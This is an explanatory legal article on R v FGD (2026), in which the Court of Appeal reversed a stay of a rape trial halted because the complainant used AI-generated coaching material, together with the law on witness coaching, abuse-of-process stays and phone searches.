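# The Court of Appeal on witnesses' use of AI after the halted Lewes rape trial (R v FGD, 2026)

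## How witnesses may prepare for a criminal trial in England and Wales

Lewes Crown Court stopped a rape trial because the complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The Court of Appeal reversed that order on 4 June 2026 in *R v FGD*. It relied on the ban on coaching witnesses that it had set out in 2005, and on long-standing law about when a judge may halt a prosecution.

### The complainant as a witness

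The two sides in a rape trial are the Crown and the defendant. The complainant, the person who says that someone committed an offence against them, is a witness. The prosecuting barrister usually acts for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases. The complainant is not that barrister's client and has no lawyer of their own in the trial.

A witness first gives evidence-in-chief, which is their account for the side that called them. The other side then cross-examines them, and the first side may ask further questions in re-examination. Under the CPS's guidance for prosecutors, *Speaking to Witnesses at Court*, a witness should learn beforehand that the defence advocate's job includes suggesting that the witness is mistaken or lying.

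In sexual cases, the complainant's evidence-in-chief is usually a recorded police interview that the jury later watches. The name "ABE interview" comes from the official guidance, *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2023), which divides the interview into phases in which the officer builds rapport, lets the witness give a free account, asks questions and closes. Cross-examination can come much later. The complainant in FGD gave the interview soon after first complaining to the police and was cross-examined some years afterwards. Anything a witness reads or hears in between cannot change the recording, but it can affect the answers in cross-examination.

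Section 28 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 lets vulnerable or intimidated witnesses, including complainants in sexual cases, record their cross-examination before the trial. Under Snaresbrook Crown Court's *s28 Protocol at Snaresbrook CC for advocates and other court users* (2020), this can only follow an Achieving Best Evidence (ABE) interview, because the aim is to have all of the witness's evidence on film. The recording remains available for a retrial if the first trial collapses.

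### Momodou and the ban on coaching

The leading case on preparing witnesses is *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005), which lawyers call Momodou. In it, the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of two detainees convicted after a riot at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire. The riot broke out on the night of 14 February 2002, when the centre had been open for about three months, and fire destroyed roughly half the building. The security company Group 4 ran most of the centre, and its detention custody officers became the main prosecution witnesses. After a trial of almost four months, a jury convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani of violent disorder, and each received four years in prison.

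Solicitors instructed by Group 4 had arranged training for some of the officers before the trial. Epstein and Williams, in *within boundaries*, an article for the barristers' magazine Counsel, explain that the training was wrong because the trainers cross-examined the officers on hypothetical case studies that resembled the real events, and because they trained witnesses together. Both sides at the trial agreed as a fact that the training had been "wholly inappropriate and improper".

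On appeal, Lord Justice Judge drew a "dramatic distinction" between witness coaching and witness familiarisation. Coaching, which he also called witness training, means working with a witness on the substance of their evidence, and the law forbids it for both prosecution and defence. Familiarisation means teaching a witness how a court works and what giving evidence is like, without discussing the facts of the case, and the court welcomed it.

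The reasons for the ban start from an older rule that witnesses should not discuss the case with one another or see one another's statements. If they do, one may change their account to fit another's, or people may suspect that they have. But Judge's reasoning, which the Court of Appeal quoted at length in FGD, also covers one-to-one training by someone who knows nothing about the case. The witness may come to sense, perhaps without realising it, which parts of their account do not quite match what others say or are "not quite what is required". An honest witness may then shift the emphasis towards a version that seems more accurate or better remembered, while a dishonest one will quickly work out how to improve the story. These risks are much greater when several witnesses are trained together.

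Judge LJ accepted that coaching does not inevitably affect a witness's evidence, but he prohibited it because the risk was constant. A court can therefore find that coaching took place without proof that the evidence changed. What should happen to the trial is a separate question, and in Momodou itself the response was fairly mild. The trial judge refused to stop the case, but he let the jury hear about the training and criticised it harshly, telling them there was "no place for witness training in our country". He withdrew the case against one defendant, where the evidence came largely from witnesses who had been through the training. The Court of Appeal held that he was right to let the rest of the case continue because the jury had heard the whole complaint in its proper context, and it dismissed the appeals.

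England's rules on preparing witnesses are strict by international standards. *The Well-educated Witness* (Soanes, 2014) places England at the cautious end of a scale of common-law countries, with the United States, where lawyers may coach witnesses, at the other. The judges in FGD wrote that witness training "is forbidden in all jurisdictions", presumably meaning the criminal, civil and family courts of England and Wales. Even on that reading, there is less authority for the ban outside criminal cases. The Bar Council's *Witness Preparation* (2005), an ethics note for barristers last reviewed in 2023, treats it as prudent to assume that the general principles in Momodou apply in civil cases too.

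### The conditions for familiarisation

The court in Momodou also laid down conditions for familiarisation by outside agencies. They do not apply to the routine help that witnesses get from the Witness Service, a support service independent of the courts. The Independent's *Friday Law Report* (2005) and the Bar Council's note both set them out:

- A solicitor or barrister with experience of criminal justice, or someone responsible to one, should normally run or supervise the sessions. Nobody involved should have personal knowledge of the matters in issue.
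- The material must have no similarity "whatever" to the issues in the trial, and nothing in it should trigger the witness's recollection of events.
- If anyone starts to discuss the actual case, the trainer must stop the discussion, explain why it is impermissible, warn that it could contaminate the evidence and pervert the course of justice, and make a note of the warning.
- The organisers must record who attended and who was responsible, and keep the programme and every document.
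- For prosecution witnesses, the organisers should send the CPS a written proposal in advance and invite its comments. For defence witnesses, they should take a barrister's advice first, and the defence lawyers must tell the trial judge.

The court also preferred trainers accredited by the Bar Council and the Law Society, but no such scheme has existed since 2016, when the regulators that had taken it over gave it up. The rest of the list still applies. The ban on coaching covers every witness, whereas these duties fall on lawyers and training firms and depend on somebody organising the preparation and being able to write to the CPS about it. Barristers are also bound by professional rule C9.4, under which they must not "rehearse, practise with or coach a witness in respect of their evidence".

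Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to reveal training goes. The Bar Council's committee thinks that prosecutors must always tell the judge and the defence about a familiarisation programme, whether or not the ordinary disclosure test would require it, because the programme bears on the integrity of the trial. That test requires the prosecution to hand over material that could help the defence or weaken the prosecution's case. Christopher Coltart (2025), a barrister who heads a business crime team, finds the equivalent duty on the defence troubling, because a defendant whose lawyers disclose training may face questions about it in front of the jury. As he points out, no statute requires the defence to disclose it, and the Bar Council's note is not presented as binding. However, the Court of Appeal called informing the judge "a matter of professional duty", and Coltart himself concedes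 that only a brave or perhaps foolish advocate would ignore that.

Practice cross-examination is the form of preparation hardest to keep from becoming coaching. The Bar Council allows it only to make witnesses more familiar with the process and more confident in it, and only on facts unlike those of any case they are likely to appear in. Barristers should refuse to take part if there is any risk that it will give the evidence a "specious quality", meaning undeserved plausibility. That wording goes back to R v Salisbury in 2004, where Mr Justice Pitchford said that proper training should not be capable of turning a lying but incompetent witness into a lying but impressive one.

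Commercial trainers work close to this limit. Epstein and Williams, barristers who are also directors of a training company, describe one format in which a witness picks subjects that matter to them personally and a barrister cross-examines them on those, so that the emotion is real but the facts are not those of the case. Soanes reports that in Ultraframe v Fielding, a civil case from 2005, the court accepted mock cross-examination but thought it highly undesirable for witnesses to choose their own topics. He also notes that this kind of training is expensive and reaches few people, and he would like a cheaper version open to all witnesses.

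A witness's evidence can suffer even without rehearsal. In R v Sarwar (2013), which Soanes also discusses, police had interviewed an accomplice turned informer 48 times. They then interviewed him again to clear up inconsistencies, and warned him that these might lead to attacks on his credibility. The Court of Appeal said that this was improper because the jury lost the chance to see him face those difficulties fresh. It was not frank coaching, the court said, since nobody had advised him how to answer or given him a practice cross-examination. The court still upheld the conviction.

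### What help a witness can have

Within these limits, a witness can get a fair amount of help, most of it free. The Witness Service, run by the charity Citizens Advice, supports witnesses for both sides. According to an information sheet on the Criminal Bar Association's website, the service is independent of the police, prosecutors and courts, and its volunteers contact witnesses before the trial, explain what giving evidence involves and offer a visit to an empty courtroom. Complainants in sexual cases may also have an independent sexual violence adviser (ISVA), a specialist supporter who can pass information between the complainant and the prosecution and may sit with the complainant while they give evidence. According to the CPS, courts vary considerably in what they let these advisers do, because people do not always understand the role.

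Witnesses may also reread their statement or watch their recorded interview before going into court. The CPS tells prosecutors to encourage this and to reassure witnesses that giving evidence is not a "memory game".

The prosecutor should also meet the witness, and the guidance sets out what they may discuss. The prosecutor explains who will ask questions and in what order, and tells the witness to listen carefully, answer truthfully, ask for a question to be repeated if they do not understand it, and say so if they do not know the answer. The prosecutor may describe the general nature of the defence, such as that the defendant says there was consent. The prosecutor should also tell the witness if the defence has received records about them, such as medical or counselling notes, or if the judge has allowed questions about their sexual history.

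A prosecutor must not go further than this by discussing the factual basis of the defence case, speculating about particular questions or talking about how to answer them. Someone takes a note of the meeting, and the prosecution has to disclose anything the witness says that might help the defence. The CPS plainly worries about excessive caution too. It calls it "unfair and unrealistic" to leave witnesses to work out for themselves what cross-examination will be like, and rejects the idea that explaining it amounts to coaching. Even with every kind of official help, a complainant will know that the defence is consent but not what the barrister will ask. The complainant in FGD turned to AI for help with those questions.

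### When a judge may stop a trial

The defence can ask the judge for a stay for abuse of process, an order that halts the prosecution, on either of two grounds, which lawyers call limbs. The first is that the defendant cannot have a fair trial. The second, as the trial judge explained it in the case behind the Court of Appeal's *R v Clive Moore & Anor*, is that a stay is necessary to protect the integrity of the courts and of criminal justice more widely. A judge can use the second ground even where a fair trial is possible, if the conduct behind the prosecution is bad enough.

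In Momodou the court accepted that the acts of an outsider, such as a company training its own staff, could in an extreme case make a fair trial impossible, even if the prosecution was not to blame. But it described the power to stop a case as "rarely exercised", and held that even great difficulties for the defence can almost always be dealt with during the trial. The jury can hear evidence or agreed facts about what happened, both barristers can address them on it, and the judge can direct them on how to treat it. The court said that, in its experience, juries "lean over backwards" to keep the prosecution from benefiting from any unfairness.

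Later judges have kept to that view. In *R v Ng and O'Reilly* (2024), a Crown Court judge had stayed a case because the prosecution's barrister did not turn up, and the Court of Appeal reversed the stay. The Lady Chief Justice said, in remarks the Law Gazette quoted, that people harmed by a crime should see their desire for justice vindicated, and that a court should prevent that "only as a last resort". She returned to the point in April 2026, in *R v HGF*.

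Coaching has nonetheless ended a recent prosecution. Mountford Chambers' *Charles Hannaford Secures Stay for Abuse of Process in Multi-Handed Re-Trial* (2026) describes a case in which the judge found that an earlier prosecution barrister had coached the complainant. The judge stayed the retrial on both grounds of abuse of process, ruling that no direction to the jury could restore the complainant's contaminated account. This is the winning side's report of a single Crown Court ruling, which does not bind other judges. Because the coach was the Crown's advocate, the second ground was also much easier to establish than it would be if a witness had sought help privately.

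A stay ends the case unless the prosecution appeals under section 58 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. To appeal, the prosecution must undertake to accept the defendant's acquittal if it fails to get permission to appeal or drops the appeal. Under section 67, the Court of Appeal may reverse the ruling only if it was wrong in law, involved an error of law or principle, or was one that the judge could not reasonably have made. The court cannot reverse a ruling merely because it would have decided differently.

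Prosecutors have met this threshold. In *Ng*, the Court of Appeal sent the case back to the Crown Court to resume. In January 2026, in *Rex v SDQ*, it allowed another prosecution appeal, this time against a judge's decision to stay a case because of delay. The prosecution in *FGD* brought the same kind of appeal.

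## The halted trial at Lewes and the appeal

The prosecution case in *R v FGD* depended on C, the only witness the prosecution called. C and the defendant had previously had casual consensual sex, but C had ended this some weeks before the night in question. That night, C was under the influence of alcohol and drugs. The prosecution said that C would not have consented to sex with the defendant and was in no condition to consent to sex with anyone, and that this would have been obvious to the defendant. The defence said that there was no penetration or, if there was, that C consented.

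Almost everything publicly known about the trial comes from the Court of Appeal's judgment of 4 June 2026. The judges left out anything that could identify the people involved so that they could publish the judgment before a retrial. They gave no dates for the trial. The press began reporting the case in late July, about seven weeks after the judgment.

### How the trial stopped

The jury had C's recorded police interview as evidence-in-chief, and the defence barrister cross-examined C. Among other things, he challenged C about where they had been at a particular time that evening. C went home after court, apparently searched their cloud storage, and produced screenshots showing where they had been and when. The next day the prosecution asked to recall C so that the jury could see the new material.

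The defence responded by asking for a full download of C's phone. The two sides may already have been disputing the disclosure of material from it. Recorder Hay ordered the download, and the trial paused for some days while it took place. The argument was about C's movements on the night and whether the defence had seen everything it should have. Nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone yet suspected C of using AI.

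The download produced two documents that looked like a record of witness coaching. When asked who they had been communicating with, C said they had "put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". The Recorder granted the defence's application for a stay. The prosecution gave notice of appeal, with the usual undertaking, and the court discharged the jury.

### The AI documents

The Court of Appeal quoted only the opening of the AI documents, to illustrate their tone, which is warm and personal. The passage includes a wish to "check in with you again", a description of the night as "the heart of the case", and a request that C make sure someone is with them or available that day. These are followed by a promise to pull together everything C has shared, so that C can see "how strong and consistent your account actually is", and to go through every question a defence lawyer might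 ask.

The next several pages contain the promised summary, followed by 24 questions, each with a suggested answer. The headings cover the events of the night, C's consent and capacity, the physical evidence and how C behaved afterwards. Lady Justice May, who gave the judgment, called the questions "highly pertinent" but did not reproduce any of them or their answers.

Material like this goes far beyond witness familiarisation, which must avoid the facts of the case. Paul Jarvis KC, who represented the prosecution on appeal, did not dispute that the documents were forbidden coaching, and the law firm Dechert points out that neither side did. The appeal judges therefore did not have to resolve the point, or say whether, for example, a list of likely questions without answers would also count as coaching.

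It is still not known who or what wrote the documents. The defence did not accept that AI had generated them and thought they might have come from a real person. The Recorder did not decide the point. He referred to "that email in combination with the notes", a phrase the appeal judgment does not explain. The Court of Appeal assumed for the purposes of the appeal that AI had written the documents in response to prompts from C. It said it did not know what the prompts were, and it did not name the AI product.

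Some reports have filled these gaps with details that are not in the judgment:

- Eastern Eye's *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony* has the court warning against tools "such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini", and says that the phone contained chat logs. The judges named no tool and described two documents.
- Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), a commentary for Australian lawyers, says that C asked "a free tool" for help "the night before". The judgment does not say what C paid or when exactly they used the AI, only that it was before cross-examination.
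- Proctor also says that the suggested answers were drawn from C's statement. The judgment says this of neither the questions nor the answers. It describes only the summary as a record of what C had recalled.

The last of these matters most, because the documents would be much less damaging if every suggested answer repeated what C had already told the police than if some of the answers originated with the AI. The defence said that nobody could now tell which had happened.

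### The Recorder's ruling

The defence barrister, Mr Whitehouse, made his application in writing, arguing that a fair trial had become impossible. His main concern was that no amount of cross-examination could adequately distinguish C's own evidence from somebody else's. The prosecution replied in writing, essentially arguing that the trial could deal with any difficulties the documents caused.

At the hearing, however, the Recorder went through the questions at length with the barrister then prosecuting, asking what would be coaching and what would be allowed. He concluded that this was coaching, "whether or not done by AI or someone else". Counsel said that he respected the decision and that what to do next was a matter for the judge, then added that perhaps the only way forward was "to proceed, essentially by not proceeding".

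It is unclear how much counsel meant to concede. He may have accepted that coaching always makes a trial unfair, or he may just have seen how the Recorder was likely to rule. The Court of Appeal called his position an "apparent concession". Jarvis argued that if his predecessor had conceded that AI coaching always makes a trial unfair, the concession was wrong and the Recorder should not have accepted it.

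The Recorder said that once there had been coaching he could not see what remedy was available. In a short spoken ruling, he adopted the defence's reasons and noted that coaching can amount to an attempt to pervert the course of justice. He quoted the sentence in *Momodou* that prohibits witness training, and held that a fair trial was impossible because C had been coached "in the way set out in great detail". A few paragraphs before that sentence, the judges in *Momodou* had explained why the trial in that case could fairly continue despite the coaching. He does not address that passage in the extracts from his ruling in the appeal judgment.

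### The arguments on appeal

Jarvis's case was that a trial is unfair only if the trial process cannot deal with the harm to the defendant. He listed steps that the Recorder could have considered:

- adjourning, so that the defence could study and investigate the documents, and starting again with a new jury if necessary
- recalling C for cross-examination about the documents, with copies for the jury
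- hearing a defence application to exclude C's evidence
- hearing a submission of no case to answer after C's further evidence, which is a request to end the trial because the prosecution evidence is too weak to convict on
- giving the jury robust directions.

Whitehouse replied that the Recorder had considered the options and found none that would work. Two of the proposals would have ended the case anyway. C was the only prosecution witness, so excluding their evidence would have left the prosecution with nothing, and a successful submission of no case would also have stopped the trial. As for directions to the jury, the suggested answers concerned the central part of C's evidence, and even the strongest warning could not help jurors work out how much influence those answers had had.

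He was right about where those two steps would have led. But the Recorder stopped the case before the defence had cross-examined C in front of the jury about the documents. Hearing C's answers first would at least have tested the evidence before any decision that it was too weak.

Whitehouse's point about influence is harder to answer. The court in *Momodou* accepted that coaching can change an honest witness's evidence without the witness noticing. If that happened here, C could honestly deny it, and further cross-examination would not reveal it. The defence had also lost some of the advantage of surprise, because C had read 24 likely questions before the defence barrister asked any. The Court of Appeal objected to a similar loss in *R v Sarwar*, the informer's case, but still upheld the conviction, so such a loss does not necessarily make a trial unfair.

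### Why the Court of Appeal reversed the stay

Lady Justice May, sitting with Mr Justice Griffiths and Judge Picton, began by saying that it was "impossible to discern" from the written arguments, the hearing or the Recorder's reasons what steps he had considered. In particular, she wanted to know why he thought that jurors could not judge C's reliability if they knew all about the AI documents and had a direction as strong as the one in *Momodou*.

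She then turned to the recorded interview, which, on the information before the court, C had given long before using AI. C had also sent texts to friends at the time. If the interview did predate C's use of AI, she reasoned, the whole of C's evidence-in-chief was "uncontaminated", and the jury would only have to compare C's answers in cross-examination with the coaching material. She thought this "precisely the kind of case" that the trial process could handle, and noted that the Recorder did not appear to have considered the point.

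Some press reports attribute the Court of Appeal's statements to the Recorder. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026), for example, says that his ruling described C's evidence as uncontaminated and stated that witness training is banned in all jurisdictions. Both statements came from the Court of Appeal, as the Law Society Gazette, on which the report relied, had correctly said. The appeal judges criticised the Recorder for overlooking that C's main evidence was sound, whereas the report implies that he accepted this and stopped the trial anyway, which would make his ruling very strange.

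The interview is a strong point for the prosecution because it gives jurors a fixed account to compare with C's answers in cross-examination. If C gave the same answer in both, the AI cannot have been its source. If an answer was new and closely followed a suggested one, the defence could compare the two. Comparison with the interview is less useful for questions that the police never asked, and it cannot show whether the preparation made C sound more confident. The AI could have influenced C's answers in cross-examination, which was the main way the defence tested C's account before the jury.

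Lady Justice May also reasoned that coaching normally happens in private, without a full record, so nobody can find out exactly what the coach suggested. Here, everything the AI "coach" had given C was "fully recorded", and the jury could see all of it or an agreed summary.

The court concluded that the Recorder was wrong to find that the defendant could not have a fair trial. Alternatively, it concluded that the stay was not a reasonable decision. It found the mistake understandable, given the apparent concession. It encouraged barristers on both sides in future cases to raise every way the trial could deal with any prejudice, so that the judge can rule on each separately.

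### The missing prompts

The court's point about the record applies to the documents only if AI wrote them. The defence thought a person might have written them. If so, that person might also have spoken to C, and the documents would be only part of the coaching.

Even if it was AI, the record has only one side of the conversation, and the court said expressly that it did not know what C's prompts were. Several law firms have made the record sound more complete. Peters & Peters' *Don’t prompt the witness* (2026) says that jurors would have had the transcript of C's interactions with the AI. Dechert refers to a clear documentary record of the "exchanges", and Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026) to an auditable record of the interactions. The opening of the documents also reads like part of a longer conversation, although the judges did not discuss this. It has a check-in with C that uses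 the word "again", calls what follows "this section", and refers to things that C has already shared.

The prompts matter because very different requests could produce the same 24 questions. A nervous witness might ask what a defence lawyer is likely to say, while another might paste in a damaging message and ask how to explain it away. Jurors would probably view these two witnesses very differently, but could not tell them apart from the AI's answers alone.

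*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a later case, *R v Gibson*, decided on 22 September 2026. A police officer had given Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. The statement drew on what the victim had said, though the court thought it read like advocacy. The officer's prompt made the purpose clear by asking for the "most tear-jerking" statement and stating that the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence". The court called this deplorable, but found that it had not increased the sentence, because the judge had relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually recounted.

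In *Godwin v Godwin*, a civil case from April 2026, the defendant and his former wife said that they had written their own statements and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. Their original drafts were missing, so the judge could not check what ChatGPT had changed or be sure that the words were their own. He treated the evidence with caution.

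*FGD* falls somewhere between the two. The court had no prompts, but it did have C's original account on video, which the judge in *Godwin* lacked. *Godwin* also suggests that a court can give evidence less weight when part of the record is missing. But the judge in *Godwin* sat alone, so the case doesn't show whether jurors can make the same adjustment.

The judgment does not state that the prompts were lost for good, or that anyone had looked for them. The adjournment Jarvis suggested would have given the defence time to look, and the defence could also have asked C about them in cross-examination. The missing prompts were therefore a reason to investigate further before deciding whether a fair trial was possible. Their absence would better support a stay if they proved unrecoverable and there was good reason to think they would have helped the defence.

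### Two other stays from April 2026

The Court of Appeal had dealt with that kind of loss six weeks earlier in *R v HGF* (2026), which Lady Justice May cited for the principle that a stay is a last resort. Unlike in *R v FGD*, the court upheld the stay and dismissed the prosecution's appeal.

The charge in *HGF* was a sexual assault in a hotel room. The defendant told the police from the start that cameras in the lobby would show the complainant flirting with him earlier in the evening. The interviewing officer said the police would look at the footage, but they never obtained it, and by the time anyone asked the hotel about cameras the recordings had probably gone. The trial judge found that the footage could have been decisive for the defence or strongly supported it, and that no direction could make up for its absence without inviting the jury to guess what was on it.

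Prosecutors usually answer this kind of complaint by pointing to the evidence that remains. Under *Ebrahim*, a 2001 case, a trial should go ahead if there is enough credible evidence, apart from what is missing, to justify a safe conviction. The prosecution in *HGF* had the complainant's own evidence, photographs of red marks on her neck and her early complaint to her father. The Lady Chief Justice held that this was the wrong test because the case depended on credibility. The right test was whether the missing footage was important for assessing the complainant's credibility. It was, and losing it deprived the defendant of his main means of challenging her.

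*Staying Power* (2026), by the defence chambers 25 Bedford Row, concludes that serious prejudice may be easier to establish than lawyers generally think. That seems fair for lost evidence, but it does not apply easily to *FGD*. The defendant in *HGF* had lost material for challenging the complainant, but the AI documents in *FGD* gave the defence barrister 24 suggested answers to put to C, and jurors would not have to guess what was in them. They might have to guess about the prompts, and in that respect the two cases are most alike. But the police had not broken a promise to secure the prompts. Nobody had shown what difference the prompts would make either, and the defendant has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a fair trial is impossible.

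The other case, *R v Monwar Hussain* (2026), is closer to *FGD* in its result. It was also a prosecution appeal in a rape case, and the Court of Appeal, with Lady Justice May presiding, decided it six days before *HGF*. The first detective had left the investigation inactive for 30 months and lost the paper file. One witness's statement was locked behind a password that nobody had kept, and others from the party the complainant had attended could no longer remember much. The trial judge stayed the case after the defence had finished its evidence. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the jury had heard about the failings and a proper direction could deal with any disadvantage.

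The court also suggested that the judge use that direction to list the things that might have put the defendant at a disadvantage, and to tell jurors that if he has been, or may have been, disadvantaged by them, they should take that into account in his favour. The list included the risk that the complainant's conversations with friends, and messages among the witnesses, had affected their memories.

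This gives the prosecution a better answer to Whitehouse than it seems to have given at Lewes. Jurors may be unable to separate C's own evidence from the AI's suggestions, but they do not have to. If they think an answer may have come from the AI, they can hold that doubt against the prosecution, which has to make them sure of guilt. The comparison with *Hussain* is limited, because seven witnesses besides the complainant had described her condition at the party in that case, while in *FGD* there was only C. A jury that heavily discounted C's answers might have little left to convict on and could well acquit, but an acquittal on the evidence is an ordinary result of a fair trial.

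The three appeals also show how far a judge's reasons can protect a stay. The judge in *HGF* explained why no direction would work, and the prosecution could not produce an adequate one even on appeal. The judge in *Hussain* wrote full reasons and drafted a direction that he thought too weak, but the Court of Appeal reversed him because it disagreed about how serious the prejudice was. A fuller ruling from Recorder Hay would have answered the complaint that he had not weighed the alternatives, but it probably would not have saved the stay, given what the court said about the recorded interview and the surviving documents.

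### The retrial

The Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal and reversed the stay. It directed that the case come before the senior judge at the relevant Crown Court within two weeks, and that the retrial take place at the earliest opportunity because the allegations were now "of some age". The defendant remained on unconditional bail.

In *Hussain* the trial judge had sent the jurors home during the appeal without discharging them, so that the same trial could resume within days. In *FGD* the jury had been discharged, so the case had to start again. C therefore faced a second cross-examination, by a defence that had the AI documents from the outset. The appeal ruling does not settle who wrote them, so the defence could still argue at the retrial that a person did. By early December 2026 there was no public report of whether the retrial had taken place, or of its outcome.

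## What the judges said about AI, phone searches and the need for rules

After reversing the stay and ordering the retrial, the Court of Appeal added two paragraphs about AI. Paragraph 23 covers witnesses who use AI to prepare and the search of C's phone. In paragraph 24, the court suggests who might make rules.

### The remarks about witnesses

Lady Justice May began by noting how common AI has become. People use it to answer everyday questions, apply for jobs, prepare for interviews and research the law, and the court thought the case "unlikely to be an isolated example". The judges did not criticise C for using it, and they did not adopt the Recorder's remark that coaching could amount to an attempt to pervert the course of justice.

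The court said that coaching witnesses in their evidence, "by any means", is not permitted. This applies the ban in *Momodou* to software, so it makes no difference whether the coaching comes from a solicitor, a friend or a chatbot. Separately, the court wanted every witness, whichever side calls them, to be "firmly discouraged" from getting ready to testify with the help of AI.

The second sentence is weaker than a ban but covers much more. A witness who asks a chatbot where the judge sits, or what re-examination means, is using AI to prepare without being coached. The same explanation from a Witness Service volunteer would be ordinary familiarisation. Read literally, the sentence means the judges want to discourage even this kind of help from AI.

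The judges gave no reason for going that far, and they may have had in mind only the sort of thing C did. But there is a practical case for the wide wording, because a conversation with a chatbot can drift from court procedure to the facts of the case, and nobody is there to stop it, explain the problem and make a note, as a human trainer must.

The court then warned that using AI could create unfairness and that, in an extreme case, a judge "may have to consider excluding evidence". It did not say what would count as extreme, but presumably meant something considerably worse than what happened at Lewes. Excluding C's evidence would have ended this prosecution, as the defence barrister pointed out, and the court had just held that ending it was wrong. An extreme case might involve live prompting. Bristows describe a case in which a witness was coached through smart glasses during cross-examination,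 and the court rejected all his evidence.

It is also unclear how the warning would work against a defence witness. Judges normally exclude unfair evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which covers only evidence the prosecution wants to rely on. The court did not name any power that would cover defence evidence.

The last two warnings concern privacy. Complainants in sexual cases who use AI may "open up further lines of enquiry" and so face a wider and more intrusive investigation of their online activity. They may also put personal information "into the public domain, in open AI", without expecting to.

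### How much legal weight the remarks carry

In an English appeal decision, only the reasoning necessary for the result binds lower courts. The rest, called *obiter dicta*, can persuade later judges but does not bind them. The appeal in *FGD* succeeded because the trial process could deal with the AI documents. The court had already announced that result before paragraphs 23 and 24, and it would have been the same without them. Trial judges therefore do not have to treat every use of AI by a witness as improper.

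The sentence about coaching restates a ban that criminal courts have applied since 2005. Applying the ban to AI is new, and because the prosecution did not dispute this, the judges heard no argument against it. The advice to discourage all AI preparation, however, has no earlier authority behind it.

In practice people will probably follow both. Bristows call *FGD* the first appellate authority on AI coaching in criminal proceedings, and Peters & Peters tell civil litigators to pay close attention to it too. A barrister who encouraged a witness to rehearse with a chatbot after June 2026 could hardly claim to have had no warning.

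The same court has since used much stronger language than "firmly discouraged". In *R v Gibson*, the September case about a police officer's AI-written victim statement, the judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement that way and that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared that way in a criminal case. According to Dolan and Hill, the police had taken the officer off frontline duties and were investigating his conduct in that case and others. The court may have been harsher partly because a police officer, unlike C, has professional duties and a disciplinary system. *Gibson* also concerned the writing of a statement, and the judges did not have to consider a witness preparing alone.

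Paragraph 24 is softer still. The court noted that the Civil Justice Council had just finished consulting on openness about AI in civil cases. It suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the CPS and the criminal rule committee "may wish to consider" how to address and regulate AI in criminal proceedings, to the extent that they were not already doing so. The judges set no deadline, asked for no report and did not require any of these bodies to act.

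Press reports made this sound firmer. The Law Society Gazette opened by saying that the judges had "called for" the three bodies to address and regulate AI, although it quoted the actual sentence later. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) says the court recommended "a similar investigation for criminal cases", but the judges had not mentioned an investigation. It also attributes some of Lady Justice May's words to a "King LJ", who did not sit on the appeal. The headline on So's report, that the judges "flag regulation concerns", is more accurate.

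### What the judges did not cover

The judges did not say that the law has gaps. They said only that three bodies might want to think about regulation. But anyone trying to turn paragraph 23 into instructions for witnesses soon finds things missing:

- The court cited no rule addressed to ordinary witnesses. The duties in *Momodou* and the Bar's rules fall on professionals, not on someone alone at home with a phone.
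- Nobody has the job of warning witnesses. The court said that witnesses "should be" discouraged but not who should do it. It could be the police officer in the case, the prosecutor, the Witness Service or, for defence witnesses, the defendant's solicitor. The judges did not record whether anyone had warned C.
- There is no line between permitted and forbidden uses. Because the prosecution accepted that the AI documents were coaching, the court did not have to consider milder uses, such as practice on invented facts.
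- Witnesses have no stated duty to declare that they used AI, and nobody has a duty to ask.
- The court described no consequences for the witness, and the only consequence it named for the evidence was possible exclusion in an extreme case.

The court's reasons for allowing the appeal partly fill the last gap, because they imply that the trial should ordinarily go on, with the AI material before the jury. It is still unknown whether anything should happen to a witness who was warned and used AI anyway.

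The missing line between acceptable and unacceptable AI use is probably the hardest gap to fill. Civil lawyers have had the same difficulty with proposed safeguards for court documents. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, from November 2026, reports uncertainty about what counts as AI "influencing" evidence, because even routine preparation and research might fall within the guidance. Until somebody draws a line for criminal witnesses, the only safe advice a police officer can give is not to use AI at all, which may be why the court's own wording was so broad.

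### The download of C's phone

The judges asked why the Recorder had ordered a download of the whole phone. Counsel told them there had been concern about how well the police had investigated such material, and that C had produced screenshots at the last minute that looked like a piecemeal selection. This left the Court of Appeal with "some concern at the broad and intrusive scope of the order". They also acknowledged that the download had produced "highly relevant documents" bearing on the reliability of C's answers in cross-examination. The judges did not rule on whether the order was right. Neither side had appealed against it, and the court had no transcript of the Recorder's reasons.

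The judges pointed to *R v Bater-James* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal considered how far investigators should go into a witness's phone. The police need a reasonable line of enquiry before they look at the phone at all, which means they must have an identifiable basis for thinking it holds material relevant to the case and cannot search it speculatively.

If there is a basis, they should begin with the least intrusive method that will work, such as looking at one exchange of messages, or taking screenshots, without keeping the phone. If they need to copy the phone, they should consider limiting the search by keyword or date. They should tell the complainant what they plan to examine and how long they will have the phone. The defence receives only what passes the disclosure test, with irrelevant personal details blacked out.

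*Bater-James* also dealt with complainants who refuse access or delete messages. A refusal does not automatically end the case. The judge should consider the reasons for it and ask whether the trial can still be fair, bearing in mind that the defence can cross-examine about the missing material and the judge can direct the jury on it.

Parliament has since put much of this into the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. Section 37 lets the police extract information from a phone if its user has handed it over voluntarily and agreed to the extraction. The officer must reasonably believe that the phone holds information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and must be satisfied that extraction is necessary and proportionate. If the officer is likely to pick up more than is needed, they must first consider whether there is another practicable way to get the information.

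Section 39 adds protections for the person whose phone it is. The police must not put undue pressure on them, and must explain in writing what information they want and why, that the person may refuse, and that the investigation will not end merely because of a refusal. If a witness refuses, a party can still ask the court for a witness summons. In *FGD* the appeal judges did not say what power the Recorder's order was made under or whether C had agreed to the download.

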